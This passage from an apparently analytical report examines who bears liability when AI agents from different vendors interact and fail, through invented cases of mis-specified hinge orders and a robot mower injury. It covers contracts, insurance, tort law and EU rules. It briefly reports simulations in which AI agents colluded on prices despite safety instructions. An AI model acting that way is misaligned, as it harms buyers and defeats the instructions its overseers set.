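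Mayer Brown's guiding principle for liability is that responsibility should follow control. If the company insists on an AI provider against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want relief from liability for resulting failures. If the integrator chose the tools, configured the agents and designed the workflow, the company will expect it to take responsibility for the whole system, at least where reasonable design or monitoring could have prevented the failure. On that view, the consultancy looks responsible for the missing hinges, because it could have followed one test order from the plan to the warehouse.

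Mayer Brown concedes that the principle is often hard to apply, because many causes of failure are outside any one party's complete control. They include poor company data, unwritten business rules, changes to other companies' models and decisions made after launch. Integrators resist guaranteeing tools they don't control. They prefer contracts that describe their choices of tools as recommendations the customer accepted, which moves much of the risk of a bad tool to the customer. As a compromise, the integrator could choose freely from an approved list and ask permission to use anything else. A contract that excuses the integrator for another vendor's failure may still make the integrator responsible for fallback plans, monitoring and coordinating the response, which is much the same work that an interface owner does.

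Morgan Lewis also assigns risk to the party in control. The vendor is responsible for producing what the contract requires, and the customer is responsible for the data and instructions it supplies and for how it uses the result. This works well with one vendor, but when there are two, each can treat the other's agent as part of the customer. The purchasing agent's vendor would call the quantity of 20,000 an instruction from the furniture maker. The planning agent's vendor would say that its plan was correct and that the furniture maker misused it. Each vendor has a reasonable argument under its own contract, and only the furniture maker is a party to both contracts.

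### The missing contract between the vendors

Mayer Brown assumes that the company contracts directly with the providers of its AI tools and authorises the integrator to work with them. Many companies like this arrangement because it keeps their data inside their own systems. The furniture maker therefore has three contracts, but its two vendors and its integrator have none with each other. The planning agent's vendor may think the other agent should accept a field for units, but it can only ask the other vendor to add one. Docker's terms explicitly prevent third parties from enforcing them, so another vendor couldn't hold Docker to promises it had made to their shared customer.

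All demands therefore have to go through the furniture maker, which can use only the rights it has negotiated. Clifford Chance warns that customers without explicit rights may be unable to get a supplier to help with an investigation or remedy a problem. The chain is longer when two companies trade. If solving the problem of the late hinges required a change to the supplier's model, the furniture maker would have to demand it from the supplier, and the supplier from its own vendor, so a missing clause in either contract can stop the repair.

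According to Outsourcing Law, a business that hires several service providers generally accepts responsibility for combining their work. The customer is therefore usually the interface owner by default, even if no one has told it so, and often lacks the rights an owner needs.

### What three caps leave unpaid

Technology contracts typically cap a supplier's liability at the customer's fees, according to Clifford Chance, and Docker's cap counts only fees from the previous twelve months. Suppose each of the furniture maker's contracts caps liability at one year's fees.

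| Party | Cap |
|---|---|
| Integrator | $150,000 |
| Purchasing agent's vendor | $36,000 |
| Planning agent's vendor | $24,000 |
| Most that all three could owe | $210,000 |
| Loss left with the furniture maker | $690,000 |

The furniture maker can recover at most 23% of its $900,000 loss, and it gets that much only if all three parties broke their contracts and enough of the loss counts. Docker's terms, for example, exclude lost profit and interruption of business. If all three contracts did the same, only the $150,000 for hinges and freight would be left to claim. (Docker also excludes incidental losses, so even the freight might not count.)

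| Assumption | Most the furniture maker recovers | Loss it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All three are in breach, and the whole loss counts | $210,000 | $690,000 |
| All three are in breach, but lost profit and idle time don't count | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Nobody is in breach | $0 | $900,000 |

The bottom row is the most likely to apply to an interface failure, unless someone gave a warranty or indemnity covering the combination. It may apply even when an agent malfunctions, because some vendors disclaim responsibility for their agents' actions. Docker, for example, makes the customer solely responsible for an agent's actions "as if Customer had performed them directly".

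The furniture maker could negotiate a higher limit for one type of claim, which Mayer Brown calls a super cap. If the integrator accepted $600,000 for interface failures, the most that all three together could owe would rise to $660,000. The integrator would want a much higher fee, and Mayer Brown doubts that either side can model the risk well enough to price it.

These caps don't require anyone to correct the quantity field, so the next order could go wrong in the same way even after all three have paid in full. If a cap covers all claims together, as Docker's does, a vendor that has already paid up to the cap may have little more to lose from a second failure.

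### A repair clause that does not depend on fault

Suppose that for $15,000 the integrator could add a step that converts pairs into single hinges. That is far less than the loss, but the companies may spend weeks arguing over who should pay it. A repair clause should let the work go ahead before they settle that dispute. The following example is for the integrator's contract and uses illustrative figures.

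1. *Trigger.* The integrator repairs any failure in the connection between the two agents, whether or not anyone has breached a contract.
2. *Time.* It begins within one working day of a report and finishes within ten. Until the agents pass a joint test, people approve every order.
3. *Cost.* The integrator pays the first $20,000 of repair costs in any year, and the furniture maker pays the rest. Anyone who turns out to have breached a contract reimburses them afterwards.
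4. *Cap.* Repair costs don't count towards the integrator's liability cap, and making a repair doesn't admit fault.

The integrator will add some of the $20,000 to its fee, but it saves money by testing the connection properly at the start. A limit on its share also makes the clause easier to accept than a guarantee of two products it doesn't control. The fourth clause prevents an integrator that has paid $150,000 in compensation from claiming it owes no further work.

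This clause can't make the vendors help, so each vendor's contract needs a matching duty to provide logs and the relevant lines of its specification, and to make an engineer available. If a vendor refuses, the integrator should choose repairs that need no change to that vendor's agent, such as the conversion step.

### Closing the gap between vendors

| Arrangement | Who can demand a repair | Main weakness |
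|---|---|---|
| Multi-party agreement | Any party, if the agreement gives it that right | Every vendor has to sign |
| Matching clauses | The customer, from each vendor | Separate disputes can have conflicting results |
| Platform terms | The platform operator, from every participant | The operator writes the terms to suit itself |
| Repair fund or insurance | Usually nobody | Money is available, but no vendor has to act |

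The British government has a ready-made *multi-party agreement* for its suppliers of computing services. Digital Marketplace's *Schedule 3* (2017) is an early draft, and a more recent contract on Contracts Finder, the government's register of public contracts, has nearly the same text. The government buyer and all the suppliers sign the agreement. The suppliers propose what they need from each other, and the buyer turns these proposals into a plan that fully details the interfaces between them. A supplier can reject the plan only if it imposes heavier obligations than the suppliers proposed.

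The agreement also requires suppliers to provide any additional cooperation that the buyer reasonably needs to keep the services running. This suits interface failures, because a supplier that has done everything in the plan must still help. A supplier that refuses is in default under its own contract with the buyer, and the buyer may have the right to drop the supplier. The agreement has the usual cap on liability and excludes indirect loss and lost profit, but it lets the buyer recover extra operating costs and wasted spending that result from a default. Under those terms, the furniture maker could plausibly claim $400,000 for the freight and the idle workshop, though the caps would still limit its recovery to $210,000.

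Disputes go to named representatives for five working days and then usually to mediation. If the parties have ten working days to agree on a mediator and another 20 to negotiate, they could spend seven weeks before going to court. They must keep performing their contracts throughout, so they need a right to pause the agents.

Offshore oil contractors have had a similar gap for decades because they work side by side for one operator without contracts between them. Some operators refuse to pass indemnities along the chain in case they become "the last man standing" (Energy Voice, 2021). The furniture maker is in much the same position. In British waters, the industry uses a mutual hold harmless deed, which the law firm CMS helped to draft. Each signatory bears its own losses even if another signatory caused them. A not-for-profit company called LOGIC runs the scheme, according to OEUK's *Offshore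 contractors urged to sign up to new industry liability allocation scheme* (2021).

Copying those terms would be a mistake. Offshore contractors all have people and equipment at risk, but the two software vendors lost nothing when the hinges ran short, so the furniture maker would bear the whole $900,000. A presentation by Clifford Chance also lists less inquiry into causes as an aim of such clauses. That saves legal fees, but repairs depend on that inquiry. The standard deed is worth copying, however, because it creates duties between companies that have never negotiated with each other. A version for AI agents could commit every signatory to share logs, join tests and help with repairs. The marine insurer Skuld identifies a drawback that would apply here too, since everyone on the project has to sign and contractors have to bring in their subcontractors.

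With *matching clauses*, the furniture maker puts the same duties into each vendor's contract, so the vendors never have to deal with each other. This takes bargaining power, and Clifford Chance accepts that customers may be unable to change the terms of off-the-shelf tools. The contracts should also send disputes about the interface to the same person. Otherwise one arbitrator could order the planning agent to count single hinges, while another orders the purchasing agent to double every quantity. The next request for 20,000 pairs would then bring 80,000 hinges instead of 40,000. Vendors' standard terms make such conflicting orders hard to avoid. Docker sends its paying British customers to arbitration in London, and another vendor might insist on a court in California.

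*Platform terms* need no negotiation, because companies accept them when they join. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post from a company that alerts customers to changes in vendors' terms, quotes JPMorgan Chase's rules for outside agents. Agents must identify themselves and label their traffic, and Chase can suspend them at its discretion. The company behind an agent is responsible for its errors even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A marketplace could use the same power to make traders correct a mismatch within ten days or leave. But Chase's rules, as quoted, impose no duties on the bank. The marketplace's terms should also require the operator to repair its own order form, and should let traders enforce repair duties against each other.

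A *repair fund* pays for repairs before anyone has settled who was responsible. Future of Sourcing's *Implementing a successful multisourcing model* describes a shared fund, which the customer may match, that pays suppliers for behaviour such as a "fix first, discuss later" attitude. If the furniture maker's three suppliers each put in 5% of their annual fees, they would raise $10,500, or $21,000 with a matching contribution. That would cover the $15,000 conversion step but almost none of the $900,000 loss. Outsourcing Law reports a harsher arrangement from the 1990s, in which some carmakers owed their assembly contractors nothing until all the contractors had done their part and the vehicle was finished. This gave every contractor a strong reason to help the slowest one, but a vendor that earns $24,000 a year would probably turn down such a deal.

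For a bespoke system, combining the integrator's repair clause with matching duties in the vendors' contracts is probably the most practical choice. A multi-party agreement is worth the extra effort if the vendors are few and the stakes are high. A customer that can't change any vendor's terms should budget for making repairs itself and limit what the agents can order without approval.

### What insurers cover

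Insurance could pay for some of the $690,000, but an ordinary policy may not respond when two working agents fail together. A general liability policy mainly covers injury and damage, and the missing hinges injured nobody and damaged nothing. In January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in these policies. (This ISO writes standard wording for American insurers and has no connection with the standards body behind ISO 26262.)

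Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley for policies that include errors and omissions cover, which companies buy against claims over mistakes in their professional work. If the integrator's policy has such an exclusion, the integrator may be unable to pay even its $150,000. Some insurers also write their own definitions of AI that include autonomous agents. A presenter in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that this could become "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role".

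In July 2026, an executive who helped write the ISO exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. By October, Insurance Business was describing them as spreading (*AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal expects some insurers to charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

Cyber insurance often covers lost business, but most policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in, according to Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. An interface failure involves no intruder, so it may not qualify. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Jones Day (2026) is more hopeful, advising policyholders that cyber or property insurance may cover the failure of a logistics platform that disrupts a supply chain. The furniture maker should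 ask its insurer about this in writing before a failure interrupts its supply of hinges.

Several companies now sell insurance specifically for AI. Rooprai and Saini mention Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose products cover risks such as false outputs and models that perform below expectations. Neither risk matches the hinge failure, in which both agents performed as specified. In April, cyber insurer Cowbell (2026) announced a policy that expressly covers AI-related incidents, with limits of up to $10 million. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company added separate liability cover in November for smaller companies that use AI agents. This cover is aimed at losses outside standard cyber and general liability policies, so it makes sense for the furniture maker to ask about it first.

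The law firm Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that insurance fully covered only about half of those losses. It concludes that a vendor's indemnity may be a customer's only protection. But according to Clifford Chance, those indemnities cover little.

Some insurers try to prevent failures as well as pay for them. AIUC, a start-up that Fortune (2025) profiled, audits agents against a standard and charges less for safer ones. Another, Harbor, plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. This monitoring might catch the problem with the hinge quantity, because both agents belong to the furniture maker. It would help less with the late deliveries, because the supplier has half of the evidence.

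Insurers also worry about many customers claiming at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that dependence on a few model providers could cause correlated losses. For example, a single model update could change how thousands of purchasing agents interpret a quantity. GovAI believes insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on matters such as incident data and standards.

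An insurer could also make repair a condition of cover. It might pay the $15,000 for the conversion step immediately but refuse to insure further automatic orders until both agents pass a joint test. This would give the furniture maker a strong reason to get the repair made, though the insurer would have only as much power over the vendors as the furniture maker's contracts provide.

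## What the law assigns when the contract is silent

When no contract covers a failure, the loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else. Most of these rules belong to *tort*, the law of civil wrongs, which applies even between people who have never dealt with each other. Tort matters most to outsiders because a vendor can cap what it owes its own customer, but a stranger injured by its agent never agreed to that cap.

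The case of the late hinges involves no injury, so this section adds a second invented case. A family's household assistant is an orchestrating agent. Before it starts the robot mower, it searches a public registry and chooses an agent that can watch the garden through the family's camera. It asks this monitoring agent whether the garden is empty, receives the answer "clear" and passes it to the mower's agent. The monitoring agent reports "clear" if it saw nobody at its last check, which may have been ten minutes ago. The mower's agent treats "clear" as meaning that nobody is there now. A neighbour has just come in to return a ladder, and the mower injures her foot. Her loss is $100,000. Three companies supplied the three agents, and every agent met its specification.

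### Component makers and integrators in the United States

Under American product liability law, the company that assembles and sells a product is liable for its defects, including defects that come from combining sound parts. The maker of a part has more protection. The usual statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts can choose to adopt. It makes the seller of a component liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

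1. The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

An interface failure can fall only under the second. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), a case that resembles the mower accident. A Sharp factory in Memphis stamped parts for microwave ovens on a line of Komatsu presses. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that shut down the line if anything broke it. At the last press, a robot that unloaded finished parts stood inside the protected area, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. McArthur Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line from the master control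 panel, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's own expert criticised the line rather than the press itself. Davis settled with Orii, the company that had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications.

A federal appeals court had asked the Tennessee judges whether state law protects a component maker in such a case. They answered that it does, unless the maker took a substantial part in the integration. That can include designing the component specifically for the finished product, helping to modify the product to accept it, or playing a large role in choosing it. Building to the buyer's specification does not count, and neither does technical advice alone. Without this limit on liability, suppliers would have to hire experts to examine every machine that contained their parts. In an earlier case the court discussed, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace's manufacturer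 knew the employer's installation plan but had not designed it, and the judge overturned a jury's verdict for the worker.

California's courts also apply section 5, according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction. If a consultancy had chosen the three garden agents, configured them and sold them as one system, it would be the natural defendant. A consultancy that sold only its time would more likely face a negligence claim, and the neighbour would have to prove that it was careless. The monitoring company would share the liability if its engineers had helped design the system, but not if it had only published a manual.

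In the actual case, the assistant did the consultancy's work. Srinivasan, writing in June 2026 on the website of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the component rule assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. A court would have to decide whether the assistant's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified. There is an argument that it did, because it wrote the procedure for choosing them, but the outcome is uncertain. The monitoring company, which took no part in any design, would probably not be liable.

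American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. They generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, so the furniture maker can't use section 5 to recover the cost of late or missing hinges.

### Warning about a dangerous combination

A manufacturer must sometimes warn about a part that someone else adds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), several companies had supplied pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but the companies often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer. Their families could recover little from the bankrupt asbestos makers and did not sue the Navy, apparently believing it was immune. They sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

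The court rejected the two simplest rules. If manufacturers had to warn of every dangerous combination they could foresee, they would have to imagine countless uses, and users would drown in warnings. If they never had to warn about parts that others added, a company could stay silent about a danger it knew its own product would create. By six votes to three, the court chose a rule in between. A manufacturer must warn when all of these conditions hold:

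- its product requires the other part
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

A product "requires" a part if the maker directs customers to add it, if the product comes with a similar part that will need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it. The court thought the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn than the maker of the part, because it knows what the finished combination will be.

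This rule binds courts only in maritime cases. On land, section 5 generally limits a component supplier's warnings to the risks of its own component, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's article *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn*. Courts in other cases could still adopt the maritime rule's reasoning. A mower that can't start until another agent reports an empty garden "requires" that report, and its maker has good reason to know that an old report is dangerous.

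The assistant is a harder case because it is useless without other agents, but its developer doesn't know which ones it will pick. Knowing that some combination may go wrong is close to the mere foreseeability that the court rejected. A general warning in the assistant's manual would not have helped the neighbour, who has never seen it. A warning from one agent to another would be more useful. The monitoring agent could attach the time of its last check, and the mower's agent could refuse anything older than a second. *DeVries* does not require companies to do this.

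### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (AB 316, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). The law does not create a new kind of liability, so the neighbour would still have to make her case under the ordinary rules.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis, found no defendant that had successfully argued that an AI system was responsible for its own actions. It cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Business groups worried that California's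 bill would also exclude legitimate evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

For interface failures, those exceptions matter more than the ban, because none of the three companies needs to argue that an AI acted on its own. The assistant's developer can say that it could not have foreseen what "clear" meant in the monitoring agent's report. The monitoring company can say that the mower should have requested a current report, and the mower's maker can say that the assistant should have passed on the time of the check. As Srinivasan observes, AB 316 doesn't settle which company must answer when several companies' systems interact.

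### The new European rules on defective products

The neighbour would have a better claim in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave the 9th, until a correction in May 2026.)

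The most important change for an interface failure is the test for a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, regardless of its maker's specification. Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. The mower could therefore be defective because it acts on a "clear" of unknown age. The monitoring agent and the assistant could be defective too, if people are entitled to expect such agents to pass on the time of a safety check.

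A component maker is liable, along with the main manufacturer, if its defective component made the whole product defective and was built into or connected to the product within the main manufacturer's control. The component maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the product's overall design or in the main manufacturer's instructions. This resembles section 5, except that here the component maker has to prove the defense.

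When several companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe the victim the full amount, and the one that pays can then pursue the others under national law. No contract can limit what they owe the victim, but a company that builds a smaller company's software into its product can agree by contract to give up its claim against that supplier. It must then bear the loss itself.

The neighbour also gets help with evidence. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and the court must presume a defect if the company doesn't. If the technology is too complex for her to prove a defect or its effect, the court must presume whichever of the two she shows is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. But it only has to disclose the records it has, so a company could benefit from keeping few.

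When an assistant selects agents at run time, it is hard to determine whether its developer controls the connection. A manufacturer controls a connection if it authorises or consents to it. Arguably, the developer consented to every agent in the registry by building an assistant that picks from them. Under the directive's recitals, however, making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent. A developer that vets a list of approved agents may therefore have a weaker defence than one that lets its assistant connect to anything. Fama Construction hoped for a similar advantage by calling itself a matchmaker between roofers and jobs.

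The furniture maker can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can claim for death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. A company that loses profit because its hinges are late must rely on its contracts or on other national law.

### Written agreements under the AI Act

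Article 25 of the EU's AI Act comes close to making interface agreements compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, though it doesn't deal with compensation. The provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any company that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt. The article also gives the provider's duties to an integrator that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

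These duties have not started yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, the relevant part of the Act applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that have their own EU safety rules. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

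The article covers what an interface owner most often lacks, technical access and a promise of help, so it is a sensible model even for companies outside its scope, such as those in the hinge orders. But it has two gaps. It links each supplier to the provider but not to the other suppliers, so two vendors may still have no contract with each other. It also depends on the provider knowing its suppliers, so a system that finds tools at run time would have to choose only among companies that have already signed, as a careful furniture maker's orchestrating agent would.

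### When nobody chose the combination

Employers usually pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and some lawyers would treat AI agents similarly. Srinivasan argues that this approach works only while there is a principal who authorised what the agent did. In the garden example, the family authorised the assistant to get the grass cut, but the assistant picked the monitoring agent and no person approved the choice. Courts could still hold that someone who delegates a task also authorises reasonable ways of doing it, so Srinivasan's objection is weaker for one handoff than for a chain of five.

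A victim can also sue several wrongdoers together, but she has to show what each contributed. Srinivasan says the interaction records needed to prove this often don't exist, and a deployer may not know which agents acted on its behalf.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about legal liability in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. They write that trouble spreading through a network of well-behaved agents has no *proximate cause*, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for tort law to attach liability to it. When agents drift into collusion, no one has the intent that some legal rules require. A claim about a defective component fails when every component works to specification.

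The first point seems too strong for the mower. The injury has a short chain of causes, and a jury could easily find that the mower's maker should have expected old reports. The point is more convincing when a failure passes through dozens of agents, or when the harm is visible only in aggregate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite simulations in which AI agents converged on collusive prices even though each had safety instructions. If purchasing agents did this with hinges, every buyer might pay a few per cent too much, but no one could prove it from a single purchase.

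Whether the third point holds depends on which law applies. It describes section 5 well, but under the European directive an agent can meet its specification and still be defective.

### Naming one defendant in advance

Srinivasan proposes that legislators decide how to divide liability when agents from several developers combine without a person's approval. She lists three options without choosing among them: a presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer, proportional shares, and joint and several liability.

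The presumption would make the assistant's developer primarily responsible unless it proved otherwise. The neighbour would know whom to sue, and the developer would have a strong reason to keep records, since it would need them to rebut the presumption. The developer also designed the method for picking other agents, so it can improve that method for every customer at once.

But the developer may not be the party in control. A deployer can configure an orchestrating agent badly or connect it to a registry that the developer advised against, and the deployer often has the only records of what happened. A presumption against the deployer would make more sense in such cases, though less so if the deployer is a family. The presumption would also apply to nobody if a group of agents had no orchestrator, as would be the case if the monitoring agent and the mower's agent had found each other in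 the registry.

A stricter alternative makes one *operator* liable to the victim. The operator cannot avoid liability by blaming others, but it can recover money from them afterwards. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed strict liability for operators of some technologies that can cause significant harm outside private settings. It defined an operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. If there were two, such as the user and a company that keeps the system running, the one with more control would be liable. The operator of a delivery robot is simple to identify. But when three companies each control one of three interacting agents, none controls the combination, so the law would have to designate the operator in advance, much as companies designate an interface owner. The operator would also need compulsory insurance, because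 without it the victim gets nothing if the operator goes bankrupt.

### Dividing the loss when one party cannot pay

Suppose a court finds the assistant's developer 50% at fault for the neighbour's injury, the mower's maker 30% and the monitoring company 20%. The developer is insolvent and pays nothing.

With *proportional shares*, each company owes only its own percentage, so the neighbour receives $30,000 and $20,000 from the two solvent companies and bears the missing $50,000 herself. Under *joint and several liability*, she can recover the whole $100,000 from either solvent company, and the two then have to divide the missing $50,000 between them.

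American courts usually divide an insolvent party's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). They cite a California case in which two solvent parties with shares of 10% and 40% ended up bearing 20% and 80% of the loss. In the garden case, the two remaining shares add up to 50%, so the mower's maker bears 30/50 of the loss, or $60,000, and the monitoring company 20/50, or $40,000.

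| Rule | Mower's maker pays (30%) | Monitoring company pays (20%) | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is liable, without insurance | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional shares | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided equally | $55,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, monitoring company pays first and recovers only the mower maker's own share | $30,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

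The last row shows why small companies fear joint and several liability. The monitoring company was responsible for a fifth of the accident but pays for 70% of it. Some states therefore apply the rule only to defendants whose share of responsibility is large enough. None of these companies would meet a 51% threshold, so the neighbour would again receive $50,000.

The advantage of proportional shares is that a company doesn't pay for somebody else's mistakes. Colorado will take this approach from January 2027 in certain discrimination cases over automated decisions, where developers and deployers will each answer for their relative fault. The disadvantage is that an innocent victim needs evidence about every company's share and bears the risk that one of them goes bankrupt. Proportional shares also weaken the incentive to make repairs, as any split of a loss does.

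Under joint and several liability, the risk that one liable company goes bankrupt falls on the other companies that contributed to the harm, which can, at least in principle, choose their partners. A mower maker that may have to pay another company's share has a reason to accept reports only from agents whose owners are insured. But agents in an open registry would have to check for insurance automatically, and small vendors without it might lose access to the market. The rule also only increases liability that already exists, so if a court finds no fault and no defect in any of the three, none of them owes anything.

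The 2019 expert group went further and proposed joint and several liability for companies that supply parts of one *commercial and technological unit*. The victim would have to show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but would not have to identify which one. To decide whether parts form a unit, courts would consider joint marketing, how closely the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

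The proposal would help a customer who bought a mower and a camera that two companies had advertised together. It removes much of the evidence problem, and companies that profit from a combination can reasonably share its risks. Agents that connect through a registry would rarely qualify as a unit, because they have no joint marketing and no exclusive connection. Treating any shared message format as proof of a unit would go too far, since a company could then owe money for the acts of thousands of strangers. The proposal still requires a fault or defect in at least one part, so a customer could hold a company liable when the evidence is missing, but not when every part was sound.

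### How mock jurors divide the blame

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment relevant to the choice between these rules. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and presented each with two of four accident scenarios involving generative AI. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server after the server's manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

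Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. Then they learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and had to divide the fault again without it. Finally, they learned legal rules for turning fault into payments and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

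About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to remove the AI, they often gave its share of the blame to someone other than the deployer. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people all first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were very different.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
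|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced the victim's compensation by the victim's own share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the third's.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Much of this was scaling, as in the second row, but in 26 of 95 answers (27%) the victim or the user received more blame than scaling alone would produce. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply among careless deployers and users of generative AI, because a user who receives the AI's share often can't pay it. They concede that this would not help in the 23 answers that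 shifted blame only to the victim.

The study also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings of fault once they knew the financial result. Under joint and several liability, for example, a sympathetic juror could assign a rich company 1% of the fault so that the victim could collect everything from it. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a liability threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only proportional rules. One participant raised a deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the full amount, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case.

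For joint and several liability without a threshold, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5. When the team combined all four rules it tested, it found a small shift of 3.9 points in the victim's favour. The results make large-scale bending of the facts unlikely but can't rule out a modest amount.

The experiment provides little evidence about interface failures, because each case involved one AI system and Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between its developer and its deployer to contracts. Nobody has shown how jurors would divide blame among an assistant, a monitoring agent and a mower that all worked as specified. If jurors already shift an AI's share of the blame onto the victim when one company is behind the system, they could plausibly shift more when three companies blame each other.

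### Compulsory records of handoffs

Every rule for dividing fault needs evidence, so Srinivasan would make companies log each handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She would also require a verifiable identity for each agent.

The best argument for making logging mandatory is that too few participants will probably do it voluntarily. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compare security across a network of agents to a public good, which invites free riding just as a shared loss does. One careless participant can also leave a gap in everyone's records, so regulating only the largest companies isn't enough.

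Logging also has drawbacks, because it would record a lot about families and trade secrets, and whoever ran a central register of agents could control access to the market. A log of messages alone would show no sign of trouble in either the hinge or the garden example, so the law would also have to require dated definitions of terms and a record of when the underlying checks were made. With those additions, compulsory logging is the most useful of the proposals for interface failures, because it helps to find a repair whichever rule decides who pays.

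### What damages leave unrepaired

Even if the neighbour receives her full $100,000, the mower will still act on an outdated "clear" signal. The companies have a financial reason to change something, but no court has ordered them to. They may decide that paying for an occasional accident costs less than a new sensor.

American product liability law rarely fills this gap. Under section 11 of the same *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government required a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. The European directive puts more pressure on manufacturers to repair. It doesn't order them to do so, but a company that controls a product's software can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

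A court can sometimes order a defendant to change its conduct, but only if somebody asks for the order, and a neighbour who has received her money may not bother. The order also normally binds only the parties to the case, so if she sued only the assistant's developer, the judge could not make the monitoring company add a time to its reports.

A regulator has fewer of these problems, since it can act before anyone sues and without dividing the blame. Safety authorities can require a manufacturer to correct or recall a dangerous product, and the AI Act gives national authorities similar powers over AI systems that present a risk. These powers apply to products and companies, so a regulator would have to choose which side of the interface to change. That choice is easy enough in the garden, where it could require mowers to check for people themselves immediately before starting.

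The American government is relying mainly on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is to hold creators liable for what they build. Legal experts doubt that current law can do this, partly because it is unclear whether a model's developer or the business using it is to blame. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

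In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, and warned them against "inadequate corrective action". A company might claim to have fixed the harm by compensating the victim. To prevent the next accident, the Force would have to specify the cause, a party that can change it and a deadline.

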